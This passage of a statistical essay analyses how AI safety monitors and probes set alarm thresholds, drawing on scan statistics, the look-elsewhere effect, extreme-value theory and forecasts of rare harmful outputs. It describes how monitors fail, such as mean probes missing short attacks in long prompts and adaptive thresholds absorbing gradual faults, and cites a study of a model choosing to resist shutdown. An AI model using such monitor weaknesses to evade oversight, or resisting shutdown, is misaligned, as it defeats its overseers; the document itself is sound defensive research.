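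In practice, the penalty makes short signals harder to detect. Walther and Perry calculate that in a record of 1,000 scores, a single score must reach 5.09 with the penalty, compared with 4.14 without it. Siegmund had criticised the method for this reason, since the signals people look for in such records are typically short. The theory's standard for a good threshold is too coarse to show the problem. Walther and Perry prove that for short signals, any threshold that meets this standard still meets it when 100 is added.

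They recommend a penalty that favours long windows less:

√(2 ln[(en/w)(1 + ln w)²])

In a record of 100,000 scores, the original penalty gives a window of 5,000 an advantage of 2.2 standard deviations over a single score. The modified penalty reduces this to 0.9. The test is then almost as sensitive to short signals as it would be without a penalty, and still considerably more sensitive to longer ones.

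Both penalties assume bell-shaped scores, but the count of highs in a short window is not bell-shaped. The blocked scan that Walther and Perry describe would suit the transcript better. It groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other, which gives about 17 groups here, and sets a separate threshold for each group. It divides the false alarm rate among the groups in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the largest share for the shortest windows. The analyst finds the thresholds by simulating the reference model, so the scores can have any distribution.

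### Layers, features and transcripts

Window length adds little to the size of a search, far less than searching the inside of a model does. Suppose the analyst records 16,000 features in each of 10 layers, where a feature is a number computed from the activations that tends to be high when a particular pattern is present. A transcript of 100,000 tokens then has 16 billion cells, one for each combination of layer, feature and token. By chance alone, about 16,000 of those cells would have a local p-value of one in a million or lower.

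Averages add up even if the cells are strongly dependent, so that expected count is still correct. The probability of seeing at least one extreme cell is harder to calculate. A Bonferroni correction would require a local p-value of about 3 in a trillion. This may be too strict, since a pattern in the text can raise many related features at once, in several layers and at neighbouring tokens. The analyst needs to estimate the effective number of separate chances, as particle physicists have done for decades.

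### The look-elsewhere effect

A new particle would appear as a bump in a graph of how often collisions produce each mass. Physicists who do not know the mass in advance have to search the whole graph, which makes false alarms more likely. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. The trial factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one, measures the size of this effect. It is about 80,000 for nine highs in a row in the transcript.

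Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a way to estimate, with little computation, the probability that a bump appears by chance anywhere in the search. At each possible particle mass, physicists calculate a number q that measures how much better the data fit a bump there than no bump. The direct method is to simulate many experiments without a particle and record the highest q in each. But physicists traditionally require five standard deviations for a discovery, which corresponds to a chance probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, and measuring a probability that small would take around 10 million simulations.

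Gross and Vitells instead count how often q rises through a low level c₀ as the mass increases. This happens several times in almost every simulation, so about a hundred simulations are enough. Earlier work by Davies shows how the average number of crossings N falls at higher levels. When the only unknowns are the strength and position of the bump,

N(c) = N(c₀) exp(−(c − c₀)/2)

and the global p-value is at most the local p-value plus N(c). In their example, q crossed the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. At c = 25, which corresponds to five standard deviations, the formula gives about 0.00002 crossings and a trial factor of 37. At three standard deviations, the trial factor is only 24. An analyst therefore cannot work out one multiplier and apply it to every result. Gross and Vitells compared the formula with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for large values of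 q.

In December 2015, the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported an excess of photon pairs with a mass of around 750 GeV. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) gives its local significance as 3.9 standard deviations, a p-value of about 1 in 20,000. The global significance was 2.1, or about 1 in 56, so correcting for the search multiplied the p-value by roughly 370. A second experiment, CMS, also had its strongest excess near 750 GeV, with a local significance of 3.4 and a global significance of 1.6.

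The excess did not reappear in the 2016 data. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reports that when ATLAS combined both years, the largest local significance between 700 and 800 GeV was 2.3, and the global significance was below 1. The 2016 data alone allowed a cleaner test, because looking only at 750 GeV involves no trial factor.

Even the local figure was open to dispute. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced the curve that ATLAS had used for ordinary photon pairs with a more flexible one, and the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2. Correcting for the number of places searched does not fix a poor reference model, but strong results can survive the correction. The Higgs boson had a trial factor of about 100 at ATLAS, which reduced its significance only from 5.9 to 5.1, according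 to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026).

The shortcut relies on q having a known distribution at each mass, and Grosso and colleagues warn that many machine-learning statistics do not meet this condition. Large physics searches instead use simulation in two stages. The MUSiC analysis at CMS first calculates a p-value for the most unusual region in each graph. It then simulates the whole set of graphs to see how often any of them would produce a p-value that small. For telemetry, the analyst could find the most unusual segment for each feature, take the smallest p-value across all features and layers, and run the same search on many ordinary transcripts for comparison.

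It is less clear which searches the correction should count. Grosso and colleagues note that the same excess can look noteworthy to a student who ran one analysis and unremarkable to the head of an experiment that ran hundreds. An analyst who reads one transcript and a company that scans millions may differ in a similar way. Grosso and colleagues recommend stating what the search covered with every global p-value, which seems the only workable rule for telemetry too.

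Looking at graphs by eye is also a search. In the 1960s, a physicist named Lynch wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked out two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

### Probes that keep the highest score

A monitor that reduces a prompt to its highest token score searches every token each time it runs, so if its threshold stays fixed, the false alarm rate should rise as prompts get longer. For example, in a January 2026 study of Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds using short prompts and then tested the probes on benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

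Some of the probes have several heads, each of which scores tokens differently. The maximum probes add up the highest score from each head. The rolling-mean probes take a weighted average of the scores in each 10-token window and use the highest average, which is a scan statistic with a fixed window. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier introduced a simpler version with 40-token windows.

| Probe | False alarms on short benign prompts | False alarms on long benign prompts | Long attacks missed |
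|---|---|---|---|
| 20-head maximum probe | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| 20-head rolling-mean probe, using single-token maxima | 0.4% | 6.53% | 0% |
| 20-head rolling-mean probe, using windows | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.19% |
| Rolling-mean probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

Length alone could explain the first row. If a long prompt offered as many chances of a false alarm as 153 independent short prompts, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1.12% to 82%. The number 153 is right only if short prompts average about 6,000 tokens. If they were shorter, the expected rise would be larger.

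The same calculation predicts a rise from 0.7% to about 66% for the selected rolling-mean probe, but its rate less than doubled. Its false alarms therefore cannot come mainly from accidental peaks that are equally likely anywhere in the text. Perhaps certain kinds of request cause most of them, in which case adding more ordinary text would make little difference. The two middle rows for the 20-head rolling-mean probe differ only in how scores are combined, so they show the benefit of windows more directly. Using windows cut false alarms on long prompts from 6.53% to 1.0%, but the probe then missed 5.19% of long attacks.

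The long prompts differed from the short ones in content as well as length. Kramár and colleagues made the long benign prompts by adding code from several software repositories to coding requests. The added code might resemble an attack more than ordinary conversation does, and these probes had not been trained on prompts of that length. The results are strong evidence that a threshold chosen on short prompts can fail badly on long ones, but they do not show how much of the failure is due to the number of tokens.

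Averaging scores over the whole prompt avoids the search but hides short attacks in long prompts. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores barely move the average. The mean probe missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 13.69% in short ones. Averages can still work well when the evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that used every token were best at recognising high-stakes conversations, and they suggest that the label often depends on the whole conversation.

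He, Sel and colleagues (April 2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make probes respond to sustained evidence, so that a few alarming technical terms in a harmless conversation about biology or chemistry don't cause a false alarm. They average the scores in every 16-token window and train the probe on the mean of the eight highest averages. For harmless conversations, they also penalise uneven scores among the windows that look most suspicious. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their method raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also work while text is being generated.

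Using eight windows is less demanding than it sounds because they overlap. A single very high token appears in 16 windows, so all of the top eight may contain it. Most of the protection against one spike probably comes from averaging over 16 tokens and from the penalty during training. On shorter conversations about other high-stakes subjects, the improvement over the closest earlier method was about 1% or less. He and colleagues also set the 1% false alarm rate on the same harmless test data they used to measure detection, so we cannot tell from their result whether the threshold would hold for much longer conversations.

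### Searching over subsets

DeepScan, a method first used on images and sound, looks for any group of inputs and any group of nodes (individual positions in a layer's activations) that are unusual together, rather than only for contiguous stretches. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) adapted it to language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*. They wanted to find false statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya" without training on labelled examples.

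The method compares each activation with the activations of the same node on B reference sentences believed to be normal. Its empirical p-value is

(1 + number of reference activations at least as high) / (1 + B)

An activation higher than all the reference values gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(1 + B). Rateike and colleagues also look for unusually low activations. If a test sentence is normal, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

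The next step is to look for a group of sentences and nodes with too many small p-values. Suppose the group contains N p-values, and N_α of them are below a cutoff α. The score is

|N_α − Nα| / √(Nα(1 − α))

DeepScan scores a group by the number of standard deviations between its actual and expected counts of small p-values. It tries ten cutoffs for what counts as small, from 0.05 to 0.5, and looks for the group with the highest score. Testing every group would be impossible, so it ranks the sentences by their share of small p-values and considers only groups taken from the top of the ranking. It then does the same for nodes, and alternates between sentences and nodes until the score stops improving.

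The highest score cannot be read as an ordinary number of standard deviations, because the search selects the sentences that produce it. Among 800 normal sentences at a single node, about 40 will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and the search can select exactly those 40. In a group of 40 chosen without regard to p-value, only two would be expected to fall below 0.05, so the score is (40 − 2)/√(40 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 27.6. Noise alone can therefore appear to be more than 27 standard deviations from normal, and searching thousands of nodes can raise the score further.

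A fair test would run the entire search on many sets of 800 normal sentences and compare the highest scores. Rateike and colleagues instead measured how well the chosen group matched the false statements, which made up 10% of the test data. For layer 20 of OPT, a language model from Facebook, their combined search for high and low activations found about 60% of all false statements, and 45% of the sentences it selected were false. For the older model BERT, only 7% to 11% of the selected sentences were false, roughly what random selection would give. The search returned a group in both cases, so finding a group is not evidence of an anomaly.

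Empirical p-values also have a lower limit. With 10,000 reference sentences, no activation can have a p-value below about 1 in 10,000, however extreme it is. A Bonferroni correction for 16 billion cells requires a p-value of 3 in a trillion, so no cell could pass with a p-value calculated from these sentences.

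## Extreme-value theory for scores beyond the reference data

When a score is higher than anything in the reference data, the analyst cannot tell how rare it is by counting the reference scores above it. The analyst can either collect far more reference data or assume that the highest ordinary scores follow a curve given by extreme-value theory and extend that curve past the data.

### Block maxima and exceedances

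One approach is to divide a long record into blocks of equal length and keep the highest score in each. Fisher and Tippett established a theorem about these block maxima, which Gnedenko later formalised. It applies if the scores are independent and share one distribution. As the blocks get longer, the rescaled maxima approach the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(highest score in a block ≤ x) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

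Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the tail shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, which maximal segment scores also follow. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on finding industrial defects with multimodal language models, notes that the theorem also requires mild regularity conditions.

Block maxima waste data because they discard the second-highest score in a block even if it exceeds every score in the other blocks. Fits to block maxima can also be sensitive to the number and size of the blocks, which is why Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) used exceedances instead in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*. They measured how far an image's activations lie from those of training images of the same class, so that a classifier could decline to label images that are unusually far away.

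Exceedances are all the scores above a high threshold u. By a theorem of Pickands, the amount y by which a score exceeds u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This σ is not the same as the one for block maxima, but ξ is, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out. There are three kinds of tail:

- If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no score can exceed u − σ/ξ.
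- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). Each additional σ makes a score about 2.7 times rarer.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability falls only as a power of the excess.

Multiplying the Pareto probability by the share of ordinary scores above u gives the local p-value. Multiplying the local p-value by the number of scores searched gives the expected count, which the Poisson formula converts to the global p-value if the scores are independent.

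Bianchi and Tirozzi (2008), in *Identifying short motifs by means of extreme value analysis*, applied the method to a scan statistic. They slid a window of 12 or 13 letters along DNA to find sites where certain proteins attach. Existing methods treated the window scores as normally distributed and used a Gumbel distribution for the highest one. The normal approximation is often poor for a sum of only 13 terms, so they fitted a Pareto tail to the scores.

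The paper's formula for the p-value of the best window has the form 1 − exp(−Λ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)). For a global p-value, Λ should be the expected number of windows above the threshold. The paper instead uses the fraction of windows above the threshold, which gives a p-value for a single window. On DNA about 2,000 letters long, this is too small for a global p-value by a factor of up to about 2,000. The paper's selections may still be sound, because the cutoff came from tests on sequences with planted sites.

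### How much the tail shape matters

Suppose 1% of a probe's ordinary scores exceed the threshold, σ is 1, and a token in the 100,000-token transcript scores 8 above the threshold.

| Tail shape ξ | Median excess over the threshold | Chance that one token scores this high | Expected number per transcript | Chance of at least one per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.67 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
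| 0 | 0.69 | 3 in a million | 0.34 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 8 in 100,000 | 8.4 | More than 99.9% |

How unusual the score is depends on the fitted shape parameter, ξ. The score is extremely rare under the first row's fit and unremarkable under the second, and under the third an ordinary transcript would contain eight like it. If ξ were −0.125 or lower, no ordinary token could score that high. Because the median excess is almost the same in every row, the evidence for which row is right comes mainly from the few highest exceedances.

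For a standard maximum-likelihood fit to k independent exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 100 exceedances and a fitted shape of zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.2, at which the score would be impossible, to 0.2, the value in the bottom row of the table. With a thousand exceedances, the interval narrows to about ±0.06. Even then, if σ stays at 1, the local p-value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 15 in a million. An analyst should therefore report the p-value for a range of plausible shapes, not only for the best fit.

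### Probabilities and logits

The tail shape also depends on whether the score is expressed as a logit or a probability. A linear probe computes a logit z and converts it to a probability p with the logistic function. When p is close to 1, 1 − p is about exp(−z). Suppose z has an exponential tail with scale s. The chance that p comes within a small distance ε of 1 is then the chance that z exceeds ln(1/ε), which is proportional to ε^(1/s). The probability therefore has a bounded tail with shape ξ = −s. If s is 1, the same tokens give a tail shape of 0 for the logit and −1 for the probability.

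The estimated chance of an event can depend on whether the model is fitted to probabilities or logits, even though the true chance does not. Suppose the threshold in the example above is p = 0.99, which is a logit of 4.6. A token that scores 8 higher on the logit scale has p = 0.9999966 and a local p-value of 3 in a million. If a fit to the probabilities places the upper limit at 0.99999 instead of 1, the estimated chance of that token's score is zero. Rounding can cause even larger errors, because a log that keeps three decimal places stores every value above 0.9995 as 1.000. Monitoring software should therefore save logits.

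### Choosing and checking the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes scores from the main body of the distribution, which need not follow the Pareto curve, while one that is too high leaves too few exceedances to fit. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Many analysts start between the 90th and 98th percentiles. For example, *Extreme-value statistics of curl-of-vorticity precursor peaks in perturbed Taylor-Green vortex turbulence* (2026) uses the 90th percentile of 1,000 values, which leaves at most about 100 exceedances.

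Bianchi and Tirozzi chose their threshold with a mean-excess plot. If the Pareto curve holds above some threshold u₀, the average excess over any higher threshold u is

(σ + ξ(u − u₀)) / (1 − ξ)

provided that ξ is below 1. This is a straight line, so the analyst plots the average excess against u and looks for the point where the plot becomes straight. The line rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential one and falls for a bounded one.

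Another check is to refit the tail at several thresholds and see whether the shape parameter ξ changes. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026), a search for flares in distant galaxies, found that the shape and the detection boundary were stable for thresholds from the 90th to the 98th percentile. The estimates become erratic if the threshold is too high. In *Modeling Nonstationary Extremal Dependence via Deep Spatial Deformations* (2025), for example, the shape varied more or drifted at the highest thresholds, where few exceedances remained.

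Passing these checks does not guarantee that the curve holds beyond the data. Under the theorem, normally distributed scores have a tail shape of 0 in the limit, but they approach it very slowly. Just above the 99th percentile, the normal curve bends like a Pareto tail with a shape of −0.13. That Pareto tail would end at about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, but about 60 in a billion normal scores would be higher.

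### SPOT

Siffer and colleagues turned the exceedance method into a running alarm in 2017. They called it SPOT, for streaming peaks over threshold. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023) credits it as the first use of extreme-value theory to detect anomalies in single time series. Its attraction was that operators no longer had to assume a distribution or tune a threshold by hand. They choose q, the chance that one ordinary score triggers an alarm, and SPOT fits a tail to an opening stretch of data. If r is the share of scores above the initial threshold u, the alarm threshold is

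z = u + (σ/ξ)[(q/r)^(−ξ) − 1]

In *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024), a score below u counts as normal. A score between u and z is a peak, which updates the threshold but does not trigger an alarm. A score above z triggers an alarm and leaves the threshold unchanged.

The alarm threshold is as sensitive to ξ as the p-value is. With r at 1%, σ at 1 and q at 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 5.0 above u when ξ is −0.1, 6.9 above when ξ is 0, and 14.9 above when ξ is 0.2. Because q is the false-alarm probability for each score, even a perfect fit would produce an average of one false alarm per transcript of 100,000 tokens. To limit false alarms to 5% of transcripts, q would have to be about 5 in 10 million.

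SPOT assumes that scores are independent and come from a distribution that does not change. Its variant DSPOT slightly relaxes the second assumption by first subtracting a moving average of normal points. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) warns that a threshold that keeps adapting may also respond to noise. A gradual fault is probably a greater danger for AI monitoring, because SPOT adds scores just below the alarm threshold to its fit. These scores raise the threshold, so SPOT can come to treat the fault as normal.

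Peaks over threshold remains in use. *FourStat* (2026) offers it, along with block maxima and simple percentiles, as a way to convert anomaly scores into alarms. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies SPOT to the scores of a forecasting model and then multiplies the threshold by an extra factor. Unless that factor is 1, the false alarm rate no longer corresponds to q, and the operator has to go back to tuning the threshold.

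*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) is more cautious. It refits the tail for each time window, limits each change in the threshold to 5%, and uses the plain percentile if there are fewer than 30 exceedances or the fit fails. It also fits the tail to the top 2% of scores and sets the alarm threshold at the level that 1% of scores exceed, so about half of the exceedances lie above the threshold. This avoids the risks of extrapolation, but an ordinary percentile would give nearly the same threshold.

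### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such tests to forecast how risky the worst of the later queries would be. For each query they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a particular behaviour. Measuring p can reveal that a query came close to causing a failure even if every answer seen so far was safe.

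They converted each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumed that ψ has an exponential tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares and extended it. The forecast for the score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 1 in 10 million, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.0003. Then −ln p has halved from 16 to 8. Halving it again to 4 gives a forecast p of 2% for one query in 10,000, and halving it once more to 2 gives 14% for one in 100,000.

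This tail is exponential in ψ but bounded in p, with a shape of −0.30 in the example and an upper limit of 1. The method therefore assumes that a large enough set of queries would include one that produces the behaviour almost every time. If a model's training kept p below some limit less than 1, the extended line would eventually overstate the risk. Jones and colleagues did not estimate the tail shape. They justified their choice with the limit theorem and an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training, and suggested testing other shapes in future work.

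The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. In most cases p was the probability of one specified harmful answer or of a key word in it, which takes little computation. Other experiments used 100,000 sets of background instructions and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The baseline in the table fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores.

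| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Average error, in orders of magnitude | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 100 to 1,000 | Not fixed | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
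| Highest p for a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because underestimates give false reassurance. For averages over groups of ten multiple-choice questions, the two methods had similar errors.

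In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest p in the test set would not rise. When p stayed below 50% in testing but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

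The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six, though Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation. They also assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They acknowledge that using only ten scores makes the line sensitive to chance and that a small test set may not reach the extreme tail.

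### Measuring small risks directly

If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will usually contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate such low rates in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and average over all the samples, counting harmless answers as zero. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

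The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method depends on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers and requires access to the model's weights. The risks are worth measuring because checking a single answer per request can miss them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

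Rewording a request could also change its risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering one request harmfully, but a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues therefore forecast the risk for a whole set of queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

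1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They cite extreme-value theory, but they take F directly from the test data and fit no tail, so the forecast cannot go beyond the highest risk in the test set. They tested it on 7,725 paraphrases, using a random 30% as test queries and the rest as deployment queries. For a level that only one test query exceeds, the formula gives about a 90% chance that at least one of the roughly 5,400 deployment queries exceeds it. For a level just above the highest test value, the formula gives a chance of zero.

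Angell and colleagues found that the forecasts were reliable for unseen queries. However, each of the 309 original requests had 25 paraphrases, so a random split almost certainly put some versions of every request in the test set. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but not how well it would work for unfamiliar ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that their more accurate measurements of p could also improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

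### Where extrapolation fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the extrapolation was less than tenfold.

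Extending a tail requires all the scores to come from one population. If they come from a mixture, any fit can fail. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is of an unusually risky kind. A test set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about 100. The test scores may lie on a perfect line but describe only the common prompts, so a forecast based on them misses the risk from the rare ones. The same problem can cause false alarms in monitoring, because a harmless kind of text missing from the calibration set may receive a tiny p-value. Fitting a separate tail to each kind of text helps only with the kinds the analyst knows about.

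The tail must also be smooth and keep the same shape. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the straight-line forecast overestimates risk if the tail is lighter than exponential and underestimates it if the tail is heavier. Many scores take only discrete values. An elicitation probability measured from 100 answers can change only in steps of 0.01, and some monitors give whole-number ratings. A continuous curve can approximate such scores, but it cannot locate an upper limit more precisely than the size of one step.

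A fit to few exceedances has random error even if the tail is perfectly exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the usual ten-point fit also tends to forecast too much risk, because it places the highest test scores slightly too low in the tail. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A large number of exceedances can also be misleading if they aren't independent. *DANTE* (2026) fitted a tail to 36,941 similarity scores from pairs of signals at two gravitational-wave detectors. Each signal appeared in many pairs, so the paper puts the effective sample size at about 608. Neighbouring tokens can overlap in a similar way, which the extremal index measures.

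Finally, the distribution must stay the same between calibration and use. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a change on a model instructed to keep a password secret. When the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Refitting the tail on recent data can account for such changes, but each refit uses fewer exceedances.

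An analyst can check all of these conditions together by hiding most of the calibration data. With a million ordinary tokens, for example, the analyst could fit the tail to 10,000 and forecast the highest scores among the rest. Success would support extrapolating by a factor of about 100 for text of the same kind. The 10,000 tokens should come from different transcripts than the hidden ones, since a random sample of tokens would put parts of the same transcript on both sides, much as the paraphrases did.

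## How dependence between neighbouring scores produces clusters

When neighbouring scores depend on one another, high scores can cluster even if the overall share of high tokens stays at 20%. Clustering makes the highest single score in a record lower than independence predicts, but makes the longest run and the highest-scoring segment much larger. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too cautious when testing the highest single score and raise far too many alarms when testing runs or segments.

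### The highest single score

Let F(u) be the probability that one score is at most u. If n scores are independent, the probability that none exceeds u is F(u)ⁿ. For many dependent sequences, the formula needs only one extra number:

P(highest of n scores ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

The extremal index, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The highest of n dependent scores behaves like the highest of nθ independent ones. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives the precise definition, which is due to Leadbetter. It uses a threshold that rises as the record gets longer, so that the expected number of scores above it stays close to a fixed value τ. The chance that no score exceeds the threshold then approaches exp(−τ) for independent scores and exp(−θτ) for dependent ones.

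The difference arises because the same expected number of high scores is grouped into fewer clusters. Suppose each score is the largest of three consecutive random numbers. One very large number then appears in three neighbouring scores, so scores above a high threshold typically come in threes, and θ is 1/3. The average cluster size is usually 1/θ, but *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (Abadi, Freitas and Freitas, 2018) constructs processes for which it is not.

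Suppose an analyst assumes independence and picks a threshold that should cause a false alarm in 5% of transcripts. If scores above it come in clusters of 2.5 on average, θ is 0.4 and the true false alarm rate is only 2%. The mistake makes the test somewhat less sensitive but causes no extra false alarms. Clustering also makes the tail shape ξ harder to estimate. With 100 exceedances in about 40 clusters, the 95% interval would be about ±0.3 instead of ±0.2.

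How much extreme scores cluster depends on the tail of their distribution as well as on the correlation between them. Buriticá and colleagues consider a sequence in which each value is φ times the previous one plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the extremal index θ is 1 for any φ between −1 and 1, so extreme values stop clustering as the threshold rises. If the noise has a heavy tail with shape ξ = 1/α, the extremal index for the absolute values is 1 − |φ|^α. With φ at 0.5, this index is 0.94 when α is 4 and 0.5 when α is 1.

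A θ of 1 describes the limit as the threshold rises, and a real threshold may not be high enough to come close to it. With normal noise and φ at 0.9, about 30% of the scores above the one-in-100,000 level are still followed immediately by another score above that level.

### Estimating the extremal index

The simplest estimators of θ divide the number of clusters by the number of scores above the threshold, so the analyst has to decide when a cluster ends. Suppose six scores exceed the threshold, at tokens 100, 101, 103, 5,000, 9,000 and 9,001. If a single lower score is enough to end a cluster, there are four clusters and the estimate of θ is 0.67. If ten lower scores in a row are needed, there are three clusters and the estimate is 0.5.

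Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, avoid this choice by using the gaps between exceedances. For independent scores, the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their average. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, and the squared ratio of standard deviation to average rises to 2/θ − 1. With θ at 0.4, for example, it is 4. For N exceedances separated by gaps Tᵢ, solving for θ and correcting for bias gives

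θ ≈ 2(Σ(Tᵢ − 1))² / ((N − 1) Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2))

with any value above 1 reduced to 1. The six scores above give 0.79, which mainly shows that six are too few. Ferro and Segers also provide a bootstrap procedure, which resamples the data to measure the estimate's uncertainty.

Buriticá and colleagues compared several estimators on 1,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 values each. They report that practitioners prefer the gap method because one setting works well for different values of θ. In their simulations, a threshold exceeded by about 156 of the 5,000 values was a good choice.

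### Runs in a transcript with memory

Now suppose a token is high with probability 0.6 if the previous token was high, and 0.1 if it was low. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The overall share of highs is still 20%, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

The first high in a run now has a different probability from the rest, so the expected number of runs of at least k highs becomes

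n × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6ᵏ⁻¹

With this dependence, a 100,000-token transcript contains on average 134 runs of at least nine consecutive high scores, compared with 0.04 if tokens were independent. The longest run is typically about 19 tokens instead of 7, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate has to set its threshold at a run of 25 tokens.

The extremal index helps to explain why the error is so large. Let each token's score be the length of the run of highs that ends there. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) uses a version of the definition that also covers some whole-number scores of this kind. Memory lowers θ for these run lengths from 0.8 to 0.4, which halves the number of separate runs for a given number of tokens that complete nine highs in a row. But it also raises the chance that a given token does so from 0.2⁹ to 0.2 × 0.6⁸, a factor of 6,561, so there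 are about 3,300 times as many runs overall. Memory changes the distribution of run lengths even when the distribution of single scores is fixed, so the protection that θ gives for the highest single score does not extend to the longest run.

Dependence also makes sums over long stretches vary more, raising the standard deviation of the total number of highs from 126 to 219. Chance then produces a total of at least 20,600 in about one transcript in 300, compared with about one in a million if tokens were independent.

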